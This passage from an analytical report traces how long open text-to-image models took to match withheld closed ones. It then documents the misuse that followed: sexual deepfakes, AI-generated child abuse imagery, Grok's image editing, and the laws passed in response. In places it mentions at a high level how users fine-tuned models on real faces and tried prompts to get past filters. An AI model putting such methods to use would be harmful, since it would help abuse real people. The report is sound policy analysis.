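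The date of the first working weights matters only for the original DALL-E, because anyone could already download ruDALL-E by the time OpenAI announced GLIDE. The last column is the least certain. For DALL-E, it ranges from CogView, which had a better FID than DALL-E on blurred pictures, to the latent-diffusion model of April 2022. That model's FID was close to GLIDE's, and raters had clearly preferred GLIDE to DALL-E.

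The lag for each pair depends on where the clock starts and stops.

| Pair | From the announcement | From the withheld model's paper | To comparable quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E to DALL-E mini | 206 days, just under 7 months | About 5 months | 4 to 15 months, with other open models |
| DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion | 138 days, 4.5 months | About the same | 4.5 to 8 months |
| Imagen to Stable Diffusion | 91 days, 3 months | The same | Version 1 probably never got there |
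| Imagen to DeepFloyd IF | 340 days, 11 months | The same | 11 months on FID, with no human test |

Measuring each lag from the paper rather than the announcement changes only the first one much, because OpenAI published the DALL-E paper several weeks after announcing the model. For Stable Diffusion, the more relevant paper is the December 2021 paper on latent diffusion, which came out eight months before the public release.

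A timeline that OpenAI published in September 2022 would make the lags longer, but several of its months are probably wrong by one. It puts DALL-E in December 2020, GLIDE in November 2021 and DALL-E 2 in March 2022, each a month before the date in the table. It also puts the paid beta in June, but OpenAI announced the beta on 20 July.

Another possible starting point is the date the public gained access. OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September 2022, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. People still on the list in late August could use the open model first.

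### Was Stable Diffusion as good?

Google's DrawBench tests compared Imagen with other models, including latent diffusion, Stable Diffusion's predecessor. For each category of prompt, Saharia and colleagues asked 25 raters about picture quality and fit to the prompt. Overall, raters strongly preferred Imagen to latent diffusion on both. They also preferred Imagen's picture quality to DALL-E 2's in all 11 categories and to GLIDE's in 10.

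Latent diffusion ranked below Imagen in these results, but Google did not test latent diffusion directly against DALL-E 2. Google chose the prompts, and the researchers did not remove unreliable raters. Stable Diffusion had much more training than the latent-diffusion model of April 2022, so it might have done better.

A later comparison includes both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, users see two pictures made from the same prompt and vote for one without knowing which model made which. The company turns the votes into Elo scores, a system that originated in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A, with score $R_A$, to model B, with score $R_B$, is

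$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

In September 2026, DALL-E 2 scored 542 on the leaderboard and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 455, which means voters would choose DALL-E 2 about 62% of the time. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in December 2022, scored 548, a tie with DALL-E 2 given the margin of error of 11 points on each score. The leaderboard does not include version 1.4, the first public release, but it was probably no better than 1.5, which had more training. By this measure, open models took eight months to catch up with DALL-E 2.

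Stability AI's own test casts some doubt on that figure. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger successor to Stable Diffusion, which the company released in July 2023, and reports a test in which people picked their favourite among pictures from four models. SDXL with an extra refining stage won 48.4% of the choices and SDXL without it 36.9%. Version 1.5 won 7.9% and version 2.1 won 6.7%, whereas Artificial Analysis has 2.1 well ahead of 1.5. The test is weak evidence for the order of the two older models, since most people chose neither. But if the two were equal, open models had caught up with DALL-E 2 by October 2022.

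The original Imagen is not on the leaderboard, so its lag is harder to estimate. Raters preferred it to DALL-E 2, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 only matched, so open models probably did not match Imagen before 2023. DeepFloyd IF had a better FID than Imagen in April 2023. But Podell and colleagues found that SDXL had a worse FID than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which people liked far less, so IF's score is weak evidence that it matched Imagen. SDXL is a plausible match. It scores 677 on the leaderboard, enough to beat DALL-E 2 in about 69% of votes, and it came out 14 months after Google announced Imagen.

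### Text, counting and long prompts

An open model could do well overall but be much worse at particular tasks. Stable Diffusion's first version could not write legible text. SDXL was better, but Podell and colleagues report that it still had trouble with longer text and sometimes produced random characters. Imagen did far better than DALL-E 2 on DrawBench's text prompts, such as a storefront with "Deep Learning" written on it. Stable Diffusion was therefore clearly behind Imagen at writing text, but not necessarily behind DALL-E 2.

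SDXL also struggled with prompts that described a detailed arrangement of objects. Podell and colleagues show it failing on a television above an empty fireplace, with a lion hugging a giraffe on the screen. In another picture, it gave a penguin a red hat and blue gloves instead of a blue hat and red gloves. DALL-E 2 made the same kind of mistake, and Podell and colleagues also suspect the CLIP-type text encoders. A training batch rarely contains captions with the same objects but their colours swapped, so training does little to make the encoders record which colour belongs to which object.

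There is less evidence about counting. Saharia and colleagues mention that CLIP, which the first version of Stable Diffusion used to encode prompts, is poor at counting. Their raters preferred T5-XXL to CLIP's text encoder on the counting prompts too. This suggests that Stable Diffusion was worse at counting than Imagen, but does not show by how much.

### Why the lags were short

Detailed papers, released components, donated computing, research already under way and public demand all helped open models appear quickly, though some mattered more than others.

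Detailed papers helped Phil Wang start writing code within a day, but Wang's Imagen project never produced general-purpose weights.

Components that others had already trained, such as VQGAN, CLIP and T5-XXL, spared every team part of the work.

Much of the delay came from waiting for computing power. Once Boris Dayma had free use of Google's chips, the DALL-E mini team took 27 days to go from a new code repository to a public demo. Stable Diffusion's main training run took about 24 days. Producing a usable model took about a month once someone had supplied the machines and most of the components existed.

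Stable Diffusion came out three months after Imagen and DeepFloyd IF eleven months after, mainly because CompVis already had a working text-to-image model when Google announced Imagen. The three-month gap is therefore almost no guide to how fast a team can copy a paper. The eleven-month gap is a better guide, though it includes any time the project spent waiting for machines.

The effect of public demand is the hardest to isolate. Demand did not start the work on Stable Diffusion, but it may have made the final training run larger or earlier.

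### From DALL-E 3 to the models of 2026

In mid-2023, open models looked close to the best closed ones. Podell and colleagues compared a test version of SDXL with version 5.1 of Midjourney, a popular hosted generator. In 17,153 comparisons, people thought SDXL followed the prompt better 54.9% of the time. Stability AI ran this test on its own model, and the test did not measure which pictures people liked more.

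OpenAI released DALL-E 3 that September. Based on Artificial Analysis' scores, voters would prefer it to SDXL about 64% of the time. The table below shows the first open model within ten points of each closed one on the same leaderboard, as it stood in late September 2026. A ten-point difference is almost a tie, since the higher-scoring model would win only 51% of votes.

| Closed model | Released | Score | First open model within ten points | Released | Score | Lag |
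|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 548 | 8 months |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5 | February 2024 | 776 | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | Infinity 8B | February 2025 | 874 | 14 months |
| Imagen 3 (v002) | December 2024 | 915 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | 944 | 9 months |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | 1010 | FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 1000 | 8 months |
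| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 1100 | None | | | Over 10 months |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 1171 | None | | | Over 5 months |

The score for GPT-4o image generation is that of GPT Image 1, the version OpenAI offered to developers in April 2025.

The five completed lags range from 5 to 14 months, with no clear trend. They probably make open models look a little faster at catching up than they are, because the two most recent closed models have not been matched yet and so have no final lag. Some lags could also be too long, because the leaderboard may lack older open models that caught up earlier. As an independent check for DALL-E 3, *Image Generators in the Arena* describes an early version of the ranking in which the higher-quality setting of DALL-E 3 was barely ahead of Playground v2.5.

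Well-known open models often beat one generation of closed models and lost to the next. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 [dev], released in August 2024, scores 841, well above DALL-E 3 but below Midjourney v6, then already eight months old. Alibaba's first Qwen-Image, from August 2025, scores 888, and voters would prefer GPT Image 1 to it about 67% of the time.

Companies now publish less of the detail needed to reimplement their models. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (listed by Artificial Analysis as GPT Image 2) describes the safety tests in detail but omits the network's design and training, which Google's Imagen paper described. Open versions of withheld capabilities have still appeared within about a year, so detailed papers may matter less than they once did. One likely reason is that large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA now train and release open models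 themselves, instead of leaving this to volunteers who have to find a sponsor.

However, they do not release everything. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026, but the leaderboard shows no open weights for its Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, which came out two months earlier and scores 53 points higher.

Text rendering is no longer a reliable way to tell open models from closed ones. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, GLM-Image, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rendered text better than both open and proprietary competitors. It uses one stage for the layout and another for the details. Its overall score is only 889, so a model can render text well without being competitive in general.

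### The lag in late 2026

In the September ranking, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 led with 1195 points. The best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1035, so voters would choose GPT Image 2.5 over it about 72% of the time. ByteDance's closed model Seedream 4.0, from September 2025, scores 1028, close to Qwen's score, and Nano Banana Pro, also closed, easily passed that score in November 2025. This puts the best open model 10 to 12 months behind closed models.

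Developers' own tests can make the gap look smaller. In *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, Martindale (2026) reports that Alibaba said Qwen-Image-2.1 beat Google's Nano Banana 2 on internal benchmarks. But in blind votes, people would prefer Nano Banana 2 about 63% of the time. Still, Qwen-Image-2.1 has only 7 billion weights and can make a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

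The lead among open models changed twice in November. On 12 November, MiniMax's H3-Image ranked first for both generating and editing pictures (爱范儿, *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜*, 2026). Later that month, Ant Group released Ming-Image-0.2-Design, which has 6 billion weights and a licence that allows commercial use (TechNode, *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work*, 2026). *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 1095, which made it the best open model but only 24th overall, about 169 points behind the leader.

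Scores on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* are not comparable over time, so they cannot be used to tell whether the gap is closing or widening. In June 2026, GPT Image 2 led Cosmos3-Super, an open NVIDIA model, by 109 points. By September, the same two models were 178 points apart. The September gap was 160 points, which does not support Faisal's conclusion that the gap is closing fast. Faisal also counts FLUX.2 [max] as an open model, which Artificial Analysis does not.

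Rankings also differ between websites. On Arena, another site where people vote on pairs of pictures, GPT Image 2 led by more than 240 points in April 2026, according to Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026). On the usual scale, that would mean winning about 80% of votes against the runner-up. On Artificial Analysis, it led Nano Banana 2 by only 47 points in September. Closed models still led Arena in August, when another one ranked second, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

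The most favourable evidence for open models comes from NVIDIA, which released the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image for non-commercial research on 25 November 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's system beat GPT Image 2 on several benchmarks, including BizGenEval (86.0 to 83.2), but lost on two others. Taken at face value, these results imply a lag of seven months. But NVIDIA tested the full system, not just the image model, and the system's reference set-up needs four data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

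In late 2026, the best open models were roughly a year behind the best closed ones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15 months. The 7-month figure relies on NVIDIA's benchmarks. The 15-month figure comes from requiring an open model to equal GPT-4o image generation, rather than come within ten points of it. Ideogram 4.0, at its higher-quality setting, was the first open model on the leaderboard to equal it, in June 2026.

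## What misuse followed, and from which models

OpenAI and Google had warned of harassment, disinformation and bias. Harassment is by far the best documented of the three, mostly as non-consensual intimate imagery and sexual images of children. The evidence links much of this abuse to a few open models, but people have also abused hosted systems, especially Grok in the winter of 2025–26.

### Sexual fakes before 2022

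People made sexual fakes long before text-to-image generators existed. Kamachee and colleagues start their history with Photoshop, which let a skilled user put one person's face on another's body. From 2017, face-swapping programs and "nudify" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, automated much of this work. Online communities devoted to sexual fakes wrote some of the software and gave it away.

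Photoshop took time and experience, while the earlier AI tools often gave unconvincing results and could not place a person in whatever scene the user described. Text-to-image generators removed these limits, but the demand already existed, so any count of sexual fakes after 2022 includes some that people would have made anyway.

### From celebrities to private people

Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people, though other researchers got some sexual pictures past its filters. Only OpenAI could see what users requested, so abuse might have gone unnoticed, but DALL-E 2 had so many users that a steady supply of intimate images of particular people would probably have surfaced.

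Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, communities had formed to make non-consensual sexual images with it and to share ways of avoiding its safeguards. Most of the early targets were celebrities.

Once users could fine-tune the model on a few photographs of a new face, anyone with pictures on social media or in a school yearbook became a possible target. Inpainting also let people turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Other developers then built these techniques into apps that required no technical skill.

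Kamachee and colleagues cite two measures of the misuse that followed. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, estimated that discussion threads about making such images of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Graphika, which analyses online networks, found that 34 services offering synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Neither figure shows how many pictures people made or which models the services used.

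Many of the people responsible were teenagers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, describes a 2023 case in Spain in its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Twenty girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of nudify apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, people circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes on Telegram, targeting more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military. Over 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

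### Downloadable models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the most detailed count of fine-tuned model variants that depict real people. Most of these variants are LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust an existing model. Anyone who downloads one can make as many pictures of the person as they like.

The researchers first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than 1,000 models had tags that referred to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975.

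Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the model family that Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024. They collected the variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those that were rarely downloaded. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person. Of these, 96.4% depicted women. None of the descriptions mentioned the person's consent.

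The share was 29% for Flux variants and 7% for Stable Diffusion variants. New "Celebrity" uploads also jumped in the month of Flux's release. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning, which is plausible, though the timing alone can't prove it.

It is harder to say how many of the models were used to make sexual pictures. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude". In the hand-labelled sample, 257 models, or about 12%, had names that pointed to sexual content, usually because the models depicted adult performers. The true share may be much higher, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures themselves. Their download figures show how easy such models were to get, but one download could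 lead to thousands of pictures or none.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for harmful models of all kinds, with data up to May 2026, using 99 keywords drawn from the sites' own rules. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then classified the results using their titles, tags, descriptions and sample pictures. In a check of 500 models, its classification was 90% accurate.

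This search found 23,947 models, but the total covers much more than abuse of real people. Zihao Wang and colleagues counted a model as harmful if it offered anything that at least one site prohibited or restricted, including infringement of intellectual property, a label they gave to 38% of the models. They also counted each version of a model separately and included copies on other sites.

About 76% of the models offered sexual content, and roughly a third of those advertised a realistic style. The researchers put 1,105 models in a category for minors in sexual contexts and 935 in the category for real people.

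The figure of 935 is far below the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai alone. Much of the difference probably comes from Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people, which Kamachee and colleagues link to new regulations and pressure from payment companies. The keyword search may also have missed models labelled only with a person's name.

The ban made these models harder to find but did not destroy them. Kamachee and colleagues report that users saved over 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite removal requests. In the *Monet* study, 12% of all the models were still accessible through an archive site after their original hosts banned them.

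Wang and colleagues also tested how much harm the specialised models add. They ran 170 of them, and 18 of the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from, on a standard set of harmful prompts. Another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07, and the specialised ones averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own category. General-purpose open models could therefore already produce much of this material. But the test did not measure how well a specialised model reproduces a particular private person's face, which may be the most dangerous ability that fine-tuning adds.

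### Did filtering the training data help?

Stability AI removed sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion version 2 but not for version 1, so comparing the two is a rough natural experiment. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on Civitai and separated those tagged as sexual from the rest.

| Version | Sexual pictures in the training data | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per 100 others |
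|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Left in | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not stated | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but the ratios imply that it also had about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds (roughly 930 against 76,000). Much of the drop therefore came from people neglecting version 2 altogether. The filter may have caused some of that neglect, since one user wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual pictures. But version 2 was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists, which gave other users a reason to avoid it.

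The drop from 49 to 20 sexual variants for every 100 others is a fairer measure of filtering's effect, and it is still large. The researchers used sexual content in general as a stand-in for non-consensual imagery, although much of it may depict imaginary people or consenting adults.

A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is not enough to rule out misuse. Alibaba said it had filtered all the training data for its open video model Wan 2.1. Yet on Civitai and a site that archives its models, the Wan 2 family made up 62% of the search results for sexual video models and 41% of the results for other video models. Alibaba gave few details of its filter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter removed too little or whether users restored the ability to make sexual videos through fine-tuning.

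### Images of child sexual abuse

The IWF's analysts may legally view abuse images, and its figures count the images and videos they have assessed as criminal. The charity's first study of AI-generated material, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), examined a single forum on the dark web, which hides its users' identities. According to the child-protection website Stella Polaris, people had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month, and the analysts selected 11,108 for assessment. Munoz Aroca's *Global collaboration needed* (2023) reports that the analysts found 2,978 that broke UK law. Of those, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like real photographs.

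In 2025 the IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*). Videos accounted for all of the growth, rising from 13 to 3,443. This implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

The number of still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) confirms that the new figure excludes video. The 40% increase would be smaller if measured against 2024, when the IWF found more still images than in 2025.

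These counts also depend on where analysts look and what people report to them. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that a single creator may post many pictures of one child, so the number of images does not show the number of victims. The IWF adds that it cannot see material that people keep offline or share through encrypted networks. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the charity handles.

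In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves removed received 420 reports from children who believed the pictures were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that people may have made some of these pictures with ordinary editing software. Greater awareness of the service could also have increased reports.

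The evidence on which models are used comes mainly from experts who monitor offenders. In 2023, Stanford's David Thiel called older versions of Stable Diffusion "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for making explicit images of children, according to the news site TribLive. In 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) still described open models as offenders' tool of choice. On one dark web forum, its analysts found 202 specialised models, some trained to reproduce known victims.

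The IWF also saw offenders warn one another against hosted models such as Grok, because a company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned people who tried to use such models. This is good evidence about offenders who take care to stay anonymous, but weaker evidence about teenagers who use nudify apps. Neither Thiel nor the IWF gives the share of images that came from each model.

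### What the American reports count

The largest figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The reports come from the public and technology companies, and most do not describe an AI-generated image.

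| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse images that Amazon's AI service found in training data | 1.1 million |
| Someone using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to tell how someone had used it | Over 133,000 |
| Someone uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to generate abuse images | Over 30,000 |
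| Abuse images that companies found in other training data | Over 12,000 |
| Someone making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | Over 3,000 |

Amazon had scanned public web images before training its models and reported any that resembled known abuse images. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a company spokesperson said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The scan was meant to find real abuse images in training data, a problem Thiel had also found in LAION-5B.

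Many people misread the figures. Nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse images, according to Techdirt, a technology news site. Amazon had people review its 1,098,047 reports from training data, confirmed 4,376, and retracted the other 99.6% as false alarms. This contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report, relayed by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, that all of Amazon's reports concerned known images of real victims.

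Without the retracted reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025, around six times the 2024 total. Part of that rise may come from companies looking harder. Companies can also report only uploads, prompts and pictures on their own services, so they don't learn of a picture made on a home computer unless the person who made it shares it. The reports are therefore a poor measure of what people do with open models, though Kamachee and colleagues cite the rise from 4,700 to 67,000 as part of the surge after Stable Diffusion's release.

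NCMEC's staff also classified more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received between 2023 and 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000. In 2024 and 2025 NCMEC identified more than 275 children whom offenders had directly victimised with AI-generated images, and many of the offenders knew the child in person. These figures are better evidence of harm than the 1.5 million reports, but they do not show which models the offenders used.

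### Grok and other hosted systems

NCMEC's reports show that people try to abuse hosted systems. In 30,000 cases, someone uploaded a file and typed a prompt. These cases are known because companies could see the attempts. NCMEC does not say how many succeeded.

The most serious known case of abuse through a hosted system involved Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that is built into the social network X. Most makers of leading closed video generators try to block sexual content, but xAI had deliberately allowed it in its generator, Grok Imagine. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched sexual forums on Reddit for the names of video generators and found that Grok accounted for 12.7% of the results. Grok's share was higher on ordinary forums than on sexual ones, while the reverse was true of the open model Wan 2. At that point, Grok seemed less closely tied to sexual use than the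 open models.

That changed within weeks, when large numbers of people began using Grok's image-editing feature in late December to make non-consensual intimate images from photographs. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026. "Sexualised" is a broader category than naked or illegal, and one hour near the peak is a poor guide to the total. Even so, the episode shows how quickly a hosted system with weak restrictions can produce such images, without users needing a graphics card, a download or a fine-tuned model.

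X restricted some of these uses after a public backlash, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make the images. Hosting a model protects people only if the company restricts its use, and xAI had chosen looser rules than OpenAI.

### Disinformation and bias

There is much less evidence that open generators led to political disinformation. Of the 23,947 models in the *Monet* study, only 20 were advertised for political misinformation. Hawkins and colleagues sorted the people depicted by the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai by occupation. Of these, 46 were actors or other people from film and television, and 25 were musicians. Nearly all the rest were adult performers or internet personalities, and the researchers did not list politicians as a group.

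These figures show what people wanted specialised models for, but they are a poor measure of disinformation. A forger has no reason to advertise, and may not need a specialised model to fake a picture of an explosion or a crowd. One convincing picture at the right moment could do more damage than thousands that nobody believes. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, and found that most studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk. The sexual abuse of real people's images is well documented, but the political harm the laboratories feared remains largely unmeasured.

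Both open and closed models showed bias, so openness was not its cause. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which generators sexualised women more often than men. They also warn that a picture can be more harmful than the prompt that produced it, so a user with no bad intentions may still get a degrading picture. The 96% of deepfake variants that depict women are a different problem, because the people who made those variants chose the targets.

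### The legal response

The first laws mostly dealt with the images and the people who share them. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images distributed without consent, including AI-generated ones, and South Korea has made it a crime even to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes. More recent laws also cover the tools. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Britain now bans adapting or distributing models to make child abuse images, and InternetUA reports that developing such a model can bring up to five years in prison. In the EU, a ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

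Such laws can put pressure on app makers, hosting sites and developers with a known address, as Civitai's ban on models of real people suggests. They are much harder to enforce against someone who runs an old model at home. According to the IWF, a federal district court in the United States has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production.

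## Did open copies defeat the case for withholding?

Withholding a model while publishing its paper could prevent harm only if four conditions held: hosted access stopped misuse, the delay gave the company time to build safeguards, nobody else offered an equivalent model in the meantime, and the paper did not reveal enough for others to reproduce the model. For DALL-E 2, the third condition failed within five months, though the others held up better.

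### The four premises

Hosted access limited misuse of DALL-E 2. *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat* (Casper, Christoffersen and Yew) describes Reddit users who tried to get pornography out of it with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit". The attempts failed, and OpenAI often banned the users. The filters were less reliable at blocking deceptive images. For The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022), a reporter edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk and generated a realistic picture of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House, although OpenAI's rules forbade both.

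Hosting also achieves little if the company sets loose rules, as later happened with Grok. Midjourney, a hosted generator with fewer restrictions than DALL-E 2, dealt with child sexual abuse images in its public feed only after a user reported them in July 2022.

The delay gave OpenAI time to improve its filters, but the company rejected its external testers' recommendation that DALL-E 2 neither generate nor accept photorealistic faces. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Post that such a ban would have kept the company from learning how to handle faces safely. Legislators needed far more time than the few months the delay provided. Maarten Sap, one of the testers, complained in September 2022 of "a severe lack of legislation", and laws aimed at the generators themselves, such as the one in Arkansas, came in 2025 or later.

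A comparable open model took about four months or more to appear, but a weaker one is enough for some kinds of misuse. For someone who wants to make a sexual fake, being able to fine-tune a model on the victim's face matters more than a small difference in quality. Hany Farid, who studies fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, said in KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'* that it took about an hour to get Stable Diffusion running. He said OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore".

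Publishing the papers weakened the case for withholding less than one might expect, because volunteers soon had code but lacked the computing power to train a good model. OpenAI helped Stable Diffusion more by releasing CLIP than by publishing its own papers.

### What a release adds to the existing risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted methods from computer security into six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds. They worked through non-consensual intimate imagery as an example:

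1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here, individuals and groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram make sexual pictures of public figures and of people they know.
2. Describe the risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of a single Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. The older software ran on home computers and had spread too widely to control. However, social media companies could remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated removals between them.
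4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open model on a particular person and pass the result to people with no technical skill. They can also get round its restrictions easily, whereas the developer of a closed model can enforce them. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally impossible to stop them spreading. They thought it feasible to act against variants built for abuse and against people who distribute the pictures.
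6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will continue to misuse the old ones, and they can share the pictures through anonymous or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk at present, and plausible defenses seem hard". Using the same steps, they estimated that the marginal risk was low for a different misuse, automatically finding software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

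Kapoor and colleagues judge that open models add considerably to the risk from intimate imagery, but they do not estimate how many pictures people would have made with older tools. Later evidence supports their judgement, particularly the millions of downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted for models built to depict real people. But this added risk does not settle whether Stability AI should have released Stable Diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework cannot weigh the added harm against the benefits of openness, or count what society loses when a company withholds a model. It also covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

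The answer also depends on what else people could use. In April 2022, the best open generator made 256-by-256-pixel images, so releasing DALL-E 2's weights would have added a lot to what people could do. By October, anyone could fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a face, and the same release would have added much less. OpenAI's filters still protected people from users who had access to DALL-E 2 and would not have looked for another program.

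### Was withholding futile?

Mostaque considered OpenAI's caution wrong and pointless. In an interview carried by Taipei Times, he objected to control by "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" and said "the instability and chaos was coming anyway". He expected people to learn to distrust pictures and thought 99% of users would have good intentions. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, compares the company's models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, whose users decide what to make with them.

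On this view, the closed companies only delayed the benefits. Some of those benefits depended on openness. Willison describes a user who, within six days of Stable Diffusion's release, ran a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame and got a rough 3D animation. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, praised the release in *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, noting that many people have the creativity to make art but cannot draw. Helping those people does not require open weights. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI made the same argument for DALL-E 2, which people could use only on OpenAI's servers.

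"Coming anyway" is a weak defence from the head of the company that released the model, because a later release by someone else would have meant fewer victims in the meantime. Even if 99% of users have good intentions, the remaining 1% of DALL-E 2's 1.5 million users would be 15,000 people. Parmy Olson, who interviewed Mostaque, agreed that another company would have released such a tool. But she objected to calling the release democratic, since democracy needs governance and nobody would police how people used the model. Mostaque replied that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord, a chat service, when it would be safe to release it.

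Farid also thought withholding had failed, but he regretted that it had. In AIhub's *Text-to-image AI* (2022), he wrote that Stability AI had made Google's and OpenAI's decisions "largely irrelevant", because the least cautious developer determines how well everyone is protected. This is right about determined abusers but less true of people who use whatever program they already have.

### Was a few months' delay worth having?

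Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Post that releasing a product in phases creates a "feedback loop where AI and society can kind of co-develop". Casper and colleagues, who are much more critical of OpenAI, also value delay because it gives regulators and safety researchers time to prepare.

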